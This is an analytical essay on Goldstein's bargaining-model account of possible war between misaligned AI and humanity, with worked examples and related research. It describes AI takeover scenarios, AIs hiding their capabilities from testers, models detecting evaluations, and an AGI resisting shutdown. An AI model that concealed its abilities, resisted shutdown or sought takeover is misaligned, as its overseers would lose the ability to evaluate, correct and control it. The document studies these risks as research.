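# Simon Goldstein's bargaining analysis of war between AI and humanity

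## The bargaining model of war and its application to AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks whether AIs and humans would fight or settle if AI systems became roughly as powerful as humanity while wanting different things. AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it has goals that its developers, or humanity at large, do not share. Goldstein thinks the many arguments in the field that go directly from misalignment to catastrophe skip a step, because most conflicts do not end in war. Fighting kills people, destroys infrastructure and costs money, so two parties with opposed interests can usually both do better by settling.

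Goldstein thinks humans and AIs might well go to war. He applies the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why states fight despite the losses, and argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong between humans and AIs: disagreement about who would win, fast shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits on fighting. He calls the chance of war "significant" but puts no number on it.

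Goldstein circulated the preprint in 2024. *AI & Society* published the final article online on 17 July 2025 and included it in the January 2026 print issue. The article is part of a larger project that Goldstein calls cultural alignment. He looks for institutions that would make cooperation worthwhile for an AI whatever its goals are, whereas technical work on alignment tries to give an AI particular goals.

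### The exchange behind the paper

In the post introducing the preprint on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, Goldstein writes that a LessWrong comment thread between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired it. He very probably meant an April 2024 exchange on the EA Forum, a closely related site. Barnett and Wei Dai argued about war in the comments on Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which shared an article in which Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The match is not certain because the exchange was on a different site from the one Goldstein names, but the people and the subject are the same.

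Barnett opened on 16 April by pointing out that large countries have different goals yet rarely try to conquer the world, mainly because war is expensive and risky compared with trade. Economists routinely model people, firms and countries as caring nothing for one another, and these models seldom predict war as the normal state of affairs. Barnett also reported asking people about genetically engineered humans and human minds running on computers. Most expected both to trade and compromise with ordinary humans, even after becoming far more powerful. Barnett saw no reason to expect AIs to behave differently.

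Wei Dai replied the next day that economists "are still pretty confused about war". The simplest model predicts a settlement, but there are many more complicated models and no consensus on which best explains actual wars. Wei Dai gave two ways a settlement could fail. The AI side might put its chance of winning at 99% while humans put their own at 50%, so that each demands more than the other will grant. Or humans might refuse a settlement because they have no assurance that a stronger AI would not dispossess them later. Barnett accepted that such a war was plausible, with a chance of perhaps more than 10%, but did not think it was the default, because humans are already irrational and most of them live in peace.

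Wei Dai's comments therefore already include two of Goldstein's three causes of war. They don't include the third, the lack of shared limits on fighting, or Goldstein's detailed argument that AI would make each cause worse.

### How the model works

Two parties, A and B, dispute resources with a total value of 1. Under the status quo, A holds a share q and B holds 1 − q. If they fight, war destroys a fraction d of the resources, the winner takes the remaining 1 − d, and the loser gets nothing. A wins with probability p, so the expected value of war is p(1 − d) for A and (1 − p)(1 − d) for B.

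A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p(1 − d). B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than (1 − p)(1 − d), which means that A's share has to stay below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range is everything between these two figures: the set of divisions that both parties prefer to war. Subtracting the lower end from the upper end gives its width:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − d) = d.

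The width of the range equals d, the fraction of the pot that war would destroy. The parties save d by not fighting, and any way of sharing that saving leaves both better off. The probability p moves the range up or down but doesn't change its width. As long as war destroys something, some deal is therefore better than war for both sides, however lopsided the odds.

Suppose A has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer peace if A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the status quo gives A only 0.3, A would rather fight than accept it. But B would rather give A another 0.15 than fight, since B would still keep 0.55. In this model, war therefore requires both a dissatisfied party and something that prevents a deal.

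| A's chance of winning (p) | Fraction destroyed (d) | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.980 to 0.990 |

The 2024 preprint misstates the range of possible bargains. Goldstein writes that the parties could agree on a share between p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d). The second expression is what B expects from war, so it must be subtracted from 1 to give the upper limit on A's share. As printed, the formula gives a range of 0.4 to 0.4 in the even contest, which leaves no room to bargain. With p at 0.3, it gives 0.24 to 0.56, and B would refuse the upper part of that range. The error doesn't undermine the argument, because Goldstein goes on to rely on the correct result that some bargain is always better than war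 for both parties.

As a simplification, a gamble in the model is worth its average payoff, so a 50% chance of 0.8 is worth the same as a certain 0.4. A party that dislikes risk would settle for less than 0.4, which widens the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes peace easier.

### Fearon's explanations and Goldstein's causes

Goldstein takes the model from the political scientist James Fearon, whose 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines what could stop rational states from reaching a deal that both prefer to war. OscarD (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, summarises Fearon's two main answers. The first is private information. Each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does and has a reason to misrepresent them to get better terms, so the two cannot solve the problem simply by sharing information. The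 second is the commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists but at least one party cannot trust the other to keep it.

Fearon's third explanation is indivisibility, meaning that no compromise is available because the parties want something they can neither share nor compensate each other for. OscarD's post uses the example of a holy site. Fearon gives this explanation less weight because states usually have several issues in dispute and can trade one against another, or they can draw lots for the prize. In the even contest above, both sides would do better to draw lots, since a coin toss for the undamaged pot is worth 0.5 to each side and a war is worth only 0.4.

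Goldstein's list of causes partly overlaps with Fearon's. His information failures include private information and bluffing, but also honest disagreement between parties who analyse the same evidence differently. Power shifts are a standard commitment problem. Missing focal points have no counterpart among Fearon's three causes. A focal point is a conspicuous option on which parties can coordinate because each expects the other to notice it, as two armies might both stop at a river. Goldstein also classes the absence of focal points as a commitment problem, although he uses it mainly to explain why a war would escalate once begun. He does not list indivisibility as a cause. He describes disputes with no obvious compromise, such as whether humans may keep an off-switch, but treats them as disputes about power.

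### What Goldstein assumes

Goldstein's analysis concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI systems that reason strategically and have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with humanity's. He mostly calls these systems "AIs".

Goldstein's case for conflicting goals starts with the systems companies are trying to build, which need goals to do valuable work on their own. Developers cannot write these goals in directly. They shape the goals in training by rewarding behaviour, and the reward may fail to capture what they wanted. A system may also learn a goal that fits the developers' intent during training but departs from it in new surroundings. Goldstein also argues from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, autonomy and resources. AIs with very different aims would therefore still compete with humans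 for these things.

Strategic reasoning is the ability to predict other agents' decisions and account for them in one's own plans. Goldstein divides it into planning, understanding others' beliefs and goals, awareness of one's own situation, and deception. He cites evidence that AI systems already had many of these skills by 2024.

Goldstein also assumes that both sides act more or less rationally, and he sets aside the motives of particular leaders and interest groups, which nobody can forecast. He calls this a worst-case analysis, meaning that war could come even if both sides played their best strategies. The label is slightly confusing, since rational parties are the most likely to find a settlement.

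A war also needs two sides capable of fighting it, and AIs have no government. Goldstein thinks they could acquire one gradually. AIs might start by going on strike at companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits AIs generally, then vote on common decisions, and later fund police forces to protect AIs from rogue humans and rogue AIs. Such forces could grow until they could resist small states and collect taxes. Online polls, cryptocurrency and cyberattacks on AIs that refuse to cooperate would serve some of the functions of human institutions. A very large corporation run by AIs in their own interest might also reach this level of power.

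War does not require a state either. Most wars today are civil wars, and Goldstein suggests that AIs living under human governments without rights, in effect as slaves, would have a strong incentive to start one. Loosely coordinated AI systems could fight it as a guerrilla war. States with weak institutions are the most prone to civil war, and an AI victory in one of them might produce the first AI state. Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal, and he intends his analysis to cover a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a union of different systems.

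### Human-level power

Goldstein describes human-level power as a wide "middle" in the range of AI capabilities. Systems far below it pose little risk. He writes that strategic models stop being interesting for systems far above it because the stronger side wins with almost no losses, just as these models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills.

In the last row of the table, an AI with a 99% chance of victory, in a war that would destroy 1% of the pot, leaves humans between 1% and 2%. A deal still exists, so Barnett was formally right to say in the 2024 thread that the models hold up under large differences in power. But the deal is worth very little to humans, and such a narrow range leaves hardly any room for error about the odds. More generally, Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it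 would get if bargaining failed. An agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both parties and still leave humans worse off than they were before AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for humans leaves them as well off as before only while it depends on what they supply, or while they can inflict losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce.

A commenter under Goldstein's post doubts that there is a wide middle range of AI capabilities in which neither side has a decisive advantage. The commenter values the paper for showing that the usual restraints on war may fail even in that range, and expects humans to lose badly under most other assumptions too. On that view, a narrow range is no comfort. AIs could also pass through the range quickly, since Goldstein expects their capabilities to grow fast. This weakens his argument less than one might expect,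 because a side that foresees being overtaken has reason to fight while the two sides are still roughly even.

The AI systems of late 2026 outperform human specialists in some intellectual work but do worse than ordinary people at much physical work, so they fall both above and below the human-level range. "Human-level" can therefore only describe an AI's overall chance of winning a conflict, which is hard to estimate from its separate abilities.

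### Unified parties

Another commenter objected that the argument involves one unified human party facing one unified AI party, which seems unlikely. Goldstein replied that the paper discusses whether AIs would be unified but does not settle the question. He wrote that the key assumption is only that one AI, or several acting collectively, gathers enough power to compete strategically with human states.

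That is a reasonable answer for the AI side, but it doesn't address the human side. Barnett had already doubted that such a war would be fought with all humans on one side and all AIs on the other, and Goldstein's reply doesn't rule out a war in which some states and AIs fight other states and AIs. HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025), a profile of Goldstein in his university's magazine, presents his scenario as two sides with similar shares of the world economy, and adds that the outcome could be messy if different generations of AI are not aligned.

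Division among humans can weaken their bargaining position even if nobody fights. Mohseni considers an AI that depends on some human input but can buy it from any of several identical groups. The groups undercut one another until each receives only what it would have had without an agreement, no matter how much the AI needs the input. This effect doesn't appear in a two-party model, where humanity has the bargaining power of a single seller.

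### Openness to negotiation

Another commenter rejects the bargaining framing altogether, arguing that a catastrophe caused by AI may be like a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The commenter adds that working out how ants might negotiate with humans would be only a small part of the ants' problem.

The ant example again raises the question of power. Goldstein excludes the hurricane example by definition, because his AIs anticipate what others will do and adjust their plans, which storms do not. His paper therefore has little bearing on the fear that AI will act like a hurricane. Still, bargaining requires less than the word suggests. Mohseni lists three conditions: the parties can have distinct preferences, each can affect how well the other does, and the division of resources depends on what each would get if cooperation stopped. The theory requires neither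 explicit talks nor any claim about the inner states of AI systems, which need only act as if they pursue goals.

A model without bargaining shows how much bargaining matters. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) imagines an AGI that earns a fixed reward in every period until humans shut it down. It can also seize control, which always succeeds but involves a one-time loss. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per period and the AGI values a reward one period later at 99% of the same reward now. Cooperating is then worth about 50 periods' reward, and taking over is worth 99 periods' reward minus the loss, so the AGI attacks unless the loss exceeds roughly 49 periods' reward. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists whenever the AGI loses nothing by attempting a takeover.

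In the bargaining model, if one party would rather fight than keep the status quo, the other side should offer it more. Saklakov holds the chance of shutdown fixed, so the humans have nothing to offer. If that chance is set to zero in the same formulas, cooperating is worth 100 periods' reward, taking over is still worth 99 minus the cost, and the AGI no longer has a reason to attack. The difficulty is then whether the AGI could believe a promise never to shut it down, which is a commitment problem that Goldstein discusses at length.

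### Earlier work and replies

Goldstein calls his paper "the first careful analysis" of a possible war between humans and AIs in its abstract, and he keeps the phrase in the journal version. Wolfhart Totschnig had raised the same possibility earlier in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an extended abstract for a computer ethics conference. Totschnig complains that the best-known writers on AI risk worry about an AGI that pursues its assigned objective in unforeseen ways, but neglect one that comes to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate them. He argues that all-out war could result because each side is vulnerable to the other, and that the search for ways to control an AGI might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The full article (2025) appeared in the journal *Foresight*.

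The conference abstract predates Goldstein's preprint by more than a year, and the preprint doesn't cite it, so the claim to be first is too broad. A narrower claim is easier to defend. In Totschnig's account, war grows out of mutual fear, and the 2023 abstract lists as a keyword "prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each side does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does. Goldstein instead starts from a model in which both sides would gain from a deal and works through the known reasons they might fail to reach one, which Barnett and Wei Dai had done only informally.

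Very few replies to Goldstein have been published. Mohseni's article appears to be the only scholarly work by another author so far that discusses the paper. Mohseni mentions it in passing, noting that earlier work compares peace with war, while Mohseni's article compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI. The news site The Debrief reported on the paper for general readers. Most of the direct criticism is still in the comments under Goldstein's own post.

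## Disagreement about who would win

When both sides agree on A's chance of winning, the bargaining range always contains a deal. But each side judges an offer by its own estimate, and the two estimates can be so far apart that no division looks better than war to both. Goldstein calls this an information failure and thinks it is unusually likely between humans and AIs.

### When disagreement removes every deal

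Let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and p_B be B's estimate of A's chance. A will not accept less than p_A(1 − d), and B will not accept less than (1 − p_B)(1 − d). No deal exists if these two minimum demands add up to more than the whole pot:

p_A(1 − d) + (1 − p_B)(1 − d) > 1.

Dividing by 1 − d and rearranging gives:

p_A − p_B > 1/(1 − d) − 1 = d/(1 − d).

How much the two sides can disagree and still reach a deal therefore depends only on how destructive the war would be. If war would destroy 1% of the pot, a gap of just over one percentage point between their estimates rules out a deal. If it would destroy half or more, a deal exists even when each side is certain of winning.

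In Wei Dai's example from the comments on Leong's post, the AI side puts its chance of winning at 99% and humans put theirs at 50%, a gap of 0.49. Peace is possible only if d/(1 − d) is at least 0.49, which means war would have to destroy at least 0.49/1.49, or about a third, of the pot.

| Fraction destroyed (d) | Largest gap that allows a deal | AI's minimum | Humans' minimum | Shares for the AI that both accept |
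|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.891 | 0.450 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.792 | 0.400 | none |
| 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.663 | 0.335 | 0.663 to 0.665 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 0.594 to 0.700 |

A side that expects to lose can still demand too much for a peaceful deal. Suppose A thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, B thinks A has only a 10% chance, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. A wants at least 32% of the total (40% of the remaining 80%) and B wants at least 72% (90% of the remaining 80%), which adds up to 104%.

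Goldstein's preprint misprints this condition. It compares A's estimate of p(1 − d) with B's estimate of 1 − p(1 − d), when the second expression should be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If both sides agree that A has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the pot, both would prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.72 and 0.92 over war, but the printed condition rules out a deal. Like the preprint's other slip, this one doesn't affect the argument in words.

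### Why the odds would be hard to estimate

Goldstein gives seven reasons why nobody could easily predict the winner. Three of them concern how little people know about AI systems. The first is that developers compare systems with benchmarks, standard tests that are often multiple-choice, and there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. The second is that developers cannot infer a system's plans from its design, because programmers don't write its strategies, which emerge in training. The third is that a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising in a new setting.

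The lack of precedent gives humans and AIs two more reasons to disagree about who would win. First, they have never fought a war with each other, whereas human enemies often have, sometimes over the same land, with familiar weapons and a fair idea of what the other side has spent on them. Second, AIs may care little about territory and fight for control of information or large parts of the internet, and there is hardly any record of such conflicts. If a war of that kind destroyed little, even a small disagreement would prevent a deal.

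The last two reasons are differences between AIs and humans. AIs will have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses; for example, biological and chemical weapons may not harm machines. AIs may also make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to say how much that speed would help in a war.

The lack of precedent leaves both sides equally uncertain, but the opacity of AI systems mainly affects humans, since an AI could know its own plans, and perhaps its own abilities, much better than its developers do. This one-sided ignorance is more likely than shared uncertainty to make the two sides' estimates of who would win differ.

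### From uncertainty to disagreement

Goldstein accepts that both sides can be uncertain about who would win without disagreeing. Two sides that know nothing about the odds could both estimate 50%, which would leave the full bargaining range open to them. He therefore gives three separate reasons to expect their estimates to differ.

One reason Goldstein gives for why AIs and humans might disagree about who would win is that they may use different tools and analyse the same data in different ways. He doesn't say whether this would raise or lower either side's estimate of its chances. Different methods often lead to the same conclusion when there is plenty of evidence, so this reason depends on evidence about such a war being scarce.

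Human overconfidence is another possible source of disagreement. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be full agents, and Goldstein expects some of them to keep seeing AIs as docile slaves even after AIs become full agents. Leaders who think this way would in effect put their own chance of victory at 100%. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, they would demand at least 80% of the total, and an AI that put its own chance of winning above 25% would rather fight than accept the rest. Goldstein's historical examples of overconfidence are the Bay of Pigs and, more tentatively, the American invasion of Iraq.

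The third reason is bluffing. Each side gains from misrepresenting its strength, as states do in Fearon's theory. Goldstein adds that bluffs may have a larger effect than usual because AI capabilities are already so uncertain.

### Whether rational parties can both be optimistic

Goldstein claims that a side which greatly overrates its chances will expect more from war than from any compromise its opponent would reasonably offer. In support, he cites a paper whose main conclusion is awkward for him. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational parties if both know that war is wasteful, war happens only if both prefer it to a settlement, and it is plain to both on the eve of war that war is coming.

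They illustrate the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. If Alice would play with a 4 or higher, Bob would reason the same way, so he would agree only with at least a 4, and her 4 could at best tie. Both players therefore decline with a 4, and the same reasoning then rules out a 5. With only 6s left, they would be certain to tie and both would pay the fee, so they never play.

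A government with encouraging reports about its own army should likewise ask why its enemy is willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to some leaders who process information imperfectly, for example by taking it at face value, and to some who start from different prior beliefs. So the fact that AIs and humans reason differently does not by itself show that the result fails to apply to them.

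Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this class of models lets one side impose peace on an opponent who strictly prefers war. In their model, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a dissatisfied opponent without knowing whether the opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer guarantees peace, while a low offer gets better terms from a weak opponent but leads to war with a strong one.

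Suppose an AI would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and war costs each side a tenth of what is at stake. A strong AI then accepts a share of 0.6 or more, and a weak one accepts 0.2 or more. If humans offer 0.6, they keep 0.4. If they offer 0.2, they keep 0.8 when the AI is weak and get a war worth 0.2 to them when it is strong. The low offer is better for them on average as long as they think the AI is less than two-thirds likely to be strong. If they put that chance at 60%, the low offer is worth 0.44 to them on average, so they rationally accept a 60% risk of war.

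In this example, humans put the AI's average chance of winning at 0.54 and a strong AI puts it at 0.7, but both would prefer a deal to war if it gave the AI a share between 0.60 and 0.64. The no-deal threshold understates the danger because humans who are unsure how strong an AI is may gamble on a low offer even when the disagreement is too small to rule out every deal.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that when either side can choose to fight, war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism can occur without war. This is an objection to calling mutual optimism the explanation of war, but it doesn't show that private information is harmless. Slantchev and Tarar's model also gives private information to only one side, which limits their result as a general theory but suits an AI that knows its own strength better than humans do. Either side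 could presumably start a war between AIs and humans, so requiring both to choose it is hard to defend here. Goldstein's conclusion still holds, but its best support is the gamble on a low offer, which requires neither human overconfidence nor different ways of reasoning.

### Overconfidence and the human record

Human overconfidence is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's assumption that both sides act more or less rationally. A rational leader who was certain that AIs were docile would reconsider after the AIs had organised a strike or stood firm in negotiations. Slantchev and Tarar distinguish rational optimism from a kind in which a leader thinks the enemy cannot see the obvious truth, and so learns nothing from the enemy's willingness to fight. A leader who sees AIs only as slaves is optimistic in this second way. Goldstein says that the bargaining model is difficult to apply to such a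 person.

Goldstein presents his analysis as showing that war could happen even if both sides played optimally, but the argument from overconfidence depends on human error. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because someone can choose the best strategy available given a mistaken belief. Still, the argument from overconfidence needs evidence about how people would actually judge AIs.

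Barnett observed that humans are already irrational and yet mostly at peace, which makes it unclear why war should become more likely if the main change is that one side becomes more rational. Wei Dai answered, in the comments on Leong's post, that humans have much more evidence about wars among themselves, which makes it easier to judge the odds. He wrote that they are more likely to have "wildly irrational beliefs" about a war with AIs.

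Wei Dai's answer is good, since people need experience to correct their mistakes and nobody would have experience of this kind of war. It gives a reason to expect a larger disagreement than usual but doesn't estimate its size. Barnett's observation also weakens it somewhat, because when war would be very destructive, the two sides can disagree a lot about who would win and still both prefer a deal. If war would destroy 40% of what is at stake, their estimates of the AI's chance of winning have to differ by more than 67 percentage points before no deal is acceptable to both.

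### Measuring abilities that an AI may hide

Goldstein proposes four remedies: better benchmarks, especially for abilities that matter in war; more interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI systems; wargames involving AI systems; and AIs that analyse data in similar ways to humans. Wargames could partly make up for the missing track record. The last remedy is less certain, because people often overrate their own side. If an AI picked up this habit from humans, the two sides' estimates would move further apart.

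Better measurement has a more serious problem, which is that the AI may not want humans to know how capable it is. Mohseni analyses a game in which humans test an AI and then either halt it or let it continue. A highly capable AI can show its ability, or hide it at some cost and risk being caught. The result is that every highly capable AI hides its ability, whether or not it is aligned with human goals, under these conditions:

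- Capability and alignment are independent, so a capable AI is neither more nor less likely to be aligned.
- Humans would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable.
- Highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans still let an apparently weak AI continue.
- Hiding costs the AI less than (1 − η)V, where η is the chance that a test exposes it and V is the value it places on continuing.

The result covers equilibria in which nobody randomises. Suppose letting a weak AI continue is worth 1 to humans, letting a known capable AI continue is worth −2 on average, and tests expose 30% of the capable AIs that hide their capabilities. Hiding then benefits a capable AI if it loses less than 70% of the value of continuing by doing so, and the result holds if no more than about 42% of AIs are highly capable.

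An aligned AI hides for much the same reason as a misaligned one: it wants to continue and can't prove that it is the kind humans would want to keep. Concealment is therefore not evidence of misalignment in Mohseni's model. The result would fail for an AI that cared little about its own continuation or was strongly averse to deception, so training AIs to be honest and to accept being halted would address the problem directly. Where the model's conditions do hold, humans underestimate the AI's strength, an error that leads them to offer too little.

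In a 2025 study that Mohseni cites, van der Weij and colleagues made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. The study shows that models can do this, but it doesn't show how often they do it unprompted. Low effort can have a similar effect without any plan to deceive. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 Redwood Research blog post, reports that AIs seem barely to try on tasks whose results are very hard to check, such as conceptual work and writing. War plans are also hard to check. The post's author also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved noticeably worse in practice than the company's published assessments had suggested. These observations are one person's experience with models that newer ones have since replaced.

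Models can also recognise when they are being tested. On the forum LessWrong, Kwa cites an experiment in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The experiment measured behaviour, not ability, but a model that can recognise a test of one can probably recognise a test of the other. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that testers must allow for systems that reason strategically about the test.

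A good test result is still informative, because a system cannot fake the solution to a hard problem unless it has seen the answer or found a way to cheat. A poor result could mean that the system lacks the ability, made little effort or hid what it can do. Tests therefore show the least an AI can do but give much less evidence about the most it can do, which humans would need to know before a war.

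Changing the consequences of a test may help more than changing the test itself. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* points out that many evaluations work only because the person tested benefits from taking part, as in a job interview, and predicts that more strategic AIs will be able to stop cooperating. Mohseni accordingly advises against basing the decision to halt an AI only on its capability. Even imperfect tests can be useful if they have consequences. *Understanding the Limitations of AI Evaluation* describes a game-theoretic analysis in which $100 of credible testing secures cooperation that would otherwise require $100,000 of credible enforcement.

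### Disclosing the odds

The two sides could try to reveal hidden information together if that is the problem. *Agenda*, an unsigned and undated proposal for trading with partially misaligned AIs, describes an AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world. It tells its developers this and offers not to attempt a takeover if they agree not to delete it and to split things 80/20. The developers then reveal defences the AI had not accounted for. Its real odds are nearer 5%, so its share shrinks.

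Dividing the pot according to the agreed odds always works in the bargaining model, because a share of p for A lies between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Many other deals are also possible. If both sides agree that the AI has a 5% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, both would prefer any share for the AI between 4% and 24% to war, so the original 20% offer would still be acceptable. The initial disagreement in this example, 20% against 5%, would rule out a deal only if war destroyed less than about 13% of the pot. Disclosure helps here mainly by starting a negotiation with an AI that would otherwise do best to hide or attack.

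Disclosure is also dangerous for whoever goes first. An AI that admits to being misaligned gives its developers a reason to delete it, and developers who explain their defences help the AI get round them. *Agenda* suggests a "negotiation box", a secure environment where an AI delegate from each side negotiates terms. Only the agreed terms come out, and the delegates' memories are then wiped. The AI would still have to believe that the box was not a trap. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, the value of such deals depends roughly on the product of what each side gains and how credible each side's offer is, so a generous offer can partly make up for low credibility.

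The delegates would also have to estimate the same odds from the same plans and defences. If AIs and humans weigh evidence as differently as Goldstein fears, they could have all the same facts and still disagree about who would win.

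## Power shifts and promises that cannot be trusted

Goldstein points out that two sides with perfect information can still fail to reach a settlement and go to war if their chances of winning may change over time. He calls such a change a power shift. For example, a deal that humans sign while they are stronger may not hold once AIs have overtaken them.

### A two-round example

Goldstein describes the problem in words, using two rounds of bargaining. The numbers below are added to illustrate this. Each round has a pot worth 1, and war destroys a fifth of whatever the two sides fight over. A war in round one settles both rounds, so the winner takes what remains of both pots. If there is no war in round one, the AI makes a final offer in round two, and humans either accept it or fight.

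Humans would win now with probability 0.8, so war is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to them. The most they can get from peace is the whole first pot plus the AI's offer in round two, and the AI will offer only what they could get by fighting then. If their chance of winning has dropped to 0.1 by that round, the offer is 0.08 and peace is worth at most 1.08, so they attack now. If their chance has dropped only to 0.5, the offer is 0.4 and peace is worth up to 1.4, so they would accept any deal that gives them more than 0.88 of the first pot.

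| Humans' later chance of winning | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.08 | humans attack |
| 0.35 | 1.28 | 1.28 | humans are indifferent |
| 0.50 | 1.28 | 1.40 | a deal exists |

The attack leaves both sides worse off than a binding deal would. Suppose the AI could bind itself to leave humans the whole first pot and 0.3 in round two. Humans would get 1.3 and the AI 0.7, whereas war gives them 1.28 and 0.32. The commitment problem is that when round two arrives, humans can get only 0.08 by fighting, and nothing makes the AI give them the other 0.22.

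The result depends partly on who makes the final offer. If humans made it, they could keep 0.28 in round two even with a 0.1 chance of winning, and peace would be worth the same to them as war.

A preventive war is one that a declining party starts before its rival grows stronger. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and, according to some scholars, Germany's role in starting the First World War because it feared Russia's growing power. The reactor attack was a single raid that did not lead to a wider war, so preventive action can stay small.

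A party that is gaining power usually does better by waiting. In the example, the AI gets 0.32 from fighting now, but if humans let it grow, it gets 0.92 in round two alone. Goldstein says the AI might still strike first if it expected an attack, though this makes sense only if striking first improves its chances.

The danger also depends on how humans rate their current position, a factor Goldstein takes from the political scientist Jack Levy. If humans have even odds of winning now, war is worth only 0.8 to them, less than the first pot alone. But even odds can be enough for an attack when there are more rounds to come. If there are three rounds and the humans' chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after the first, war is worth 1.2 to them and peace at most 1.16.

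### Why AIs would gain power

Goldstein expects AIs to gain power for three reasons: scaling laws, sudden new abilities and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. His evidence for scaling laws and sudden abilities comes mostly from papers published between 2020 and 2022 about models much weaker than those of 2026.

Scaling laws relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the data and computing power used to train it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power lowers it by a roughly constant percentage. Goldstein infers that AIs will keep improving as long as companies have a financial reason to spend more, and that better AIs may be more likely to win a war. Scaling laws on their own suggest that growth will be fairly smooth and predictable, and bargaining works best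 under those conditions.

Goldstein's evidence for sudden abilities is a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who found tasks on which models failed almost completely until they reached a certain scale and then did much better. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. For example, if a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model whose accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90% will see its score rise from about 0.1% to about 35%.

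If this objection is right, sudden abilities are easier to foresee, but they may be no less dangerous. A cyberattack that fails unless ten steps in a row succeed is also all-or-nothing, so steady progress on each step could still produce a sudden change in military power. Such abilities are still hard to forecast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) expects further transformative capabilities as the loss of OpenAI's models keeps falling, but admits to not knowing what they will be.

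The same post included OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend broke in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

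The cause is disputed. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then benefited all at once from two years of delayed research and unused computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Loss is therefore a poor guide to an AI's power over short periods.

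Even if gw's explanation is right, years of little change followed by a leap would be close to the discontinuous shift Goldstein fears. The cause matters more for what happens next, since a backlog of research runs out but self-improvement might keep accelerating. Goldstein takes the worry about self-improvement from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that each improvement could speed up the next and produce exponential growth.

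The evidence that AI has begun to improve itself is substantial but not conclusive. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably driven much of Anthropic's speed-up but had no decisive evidence.

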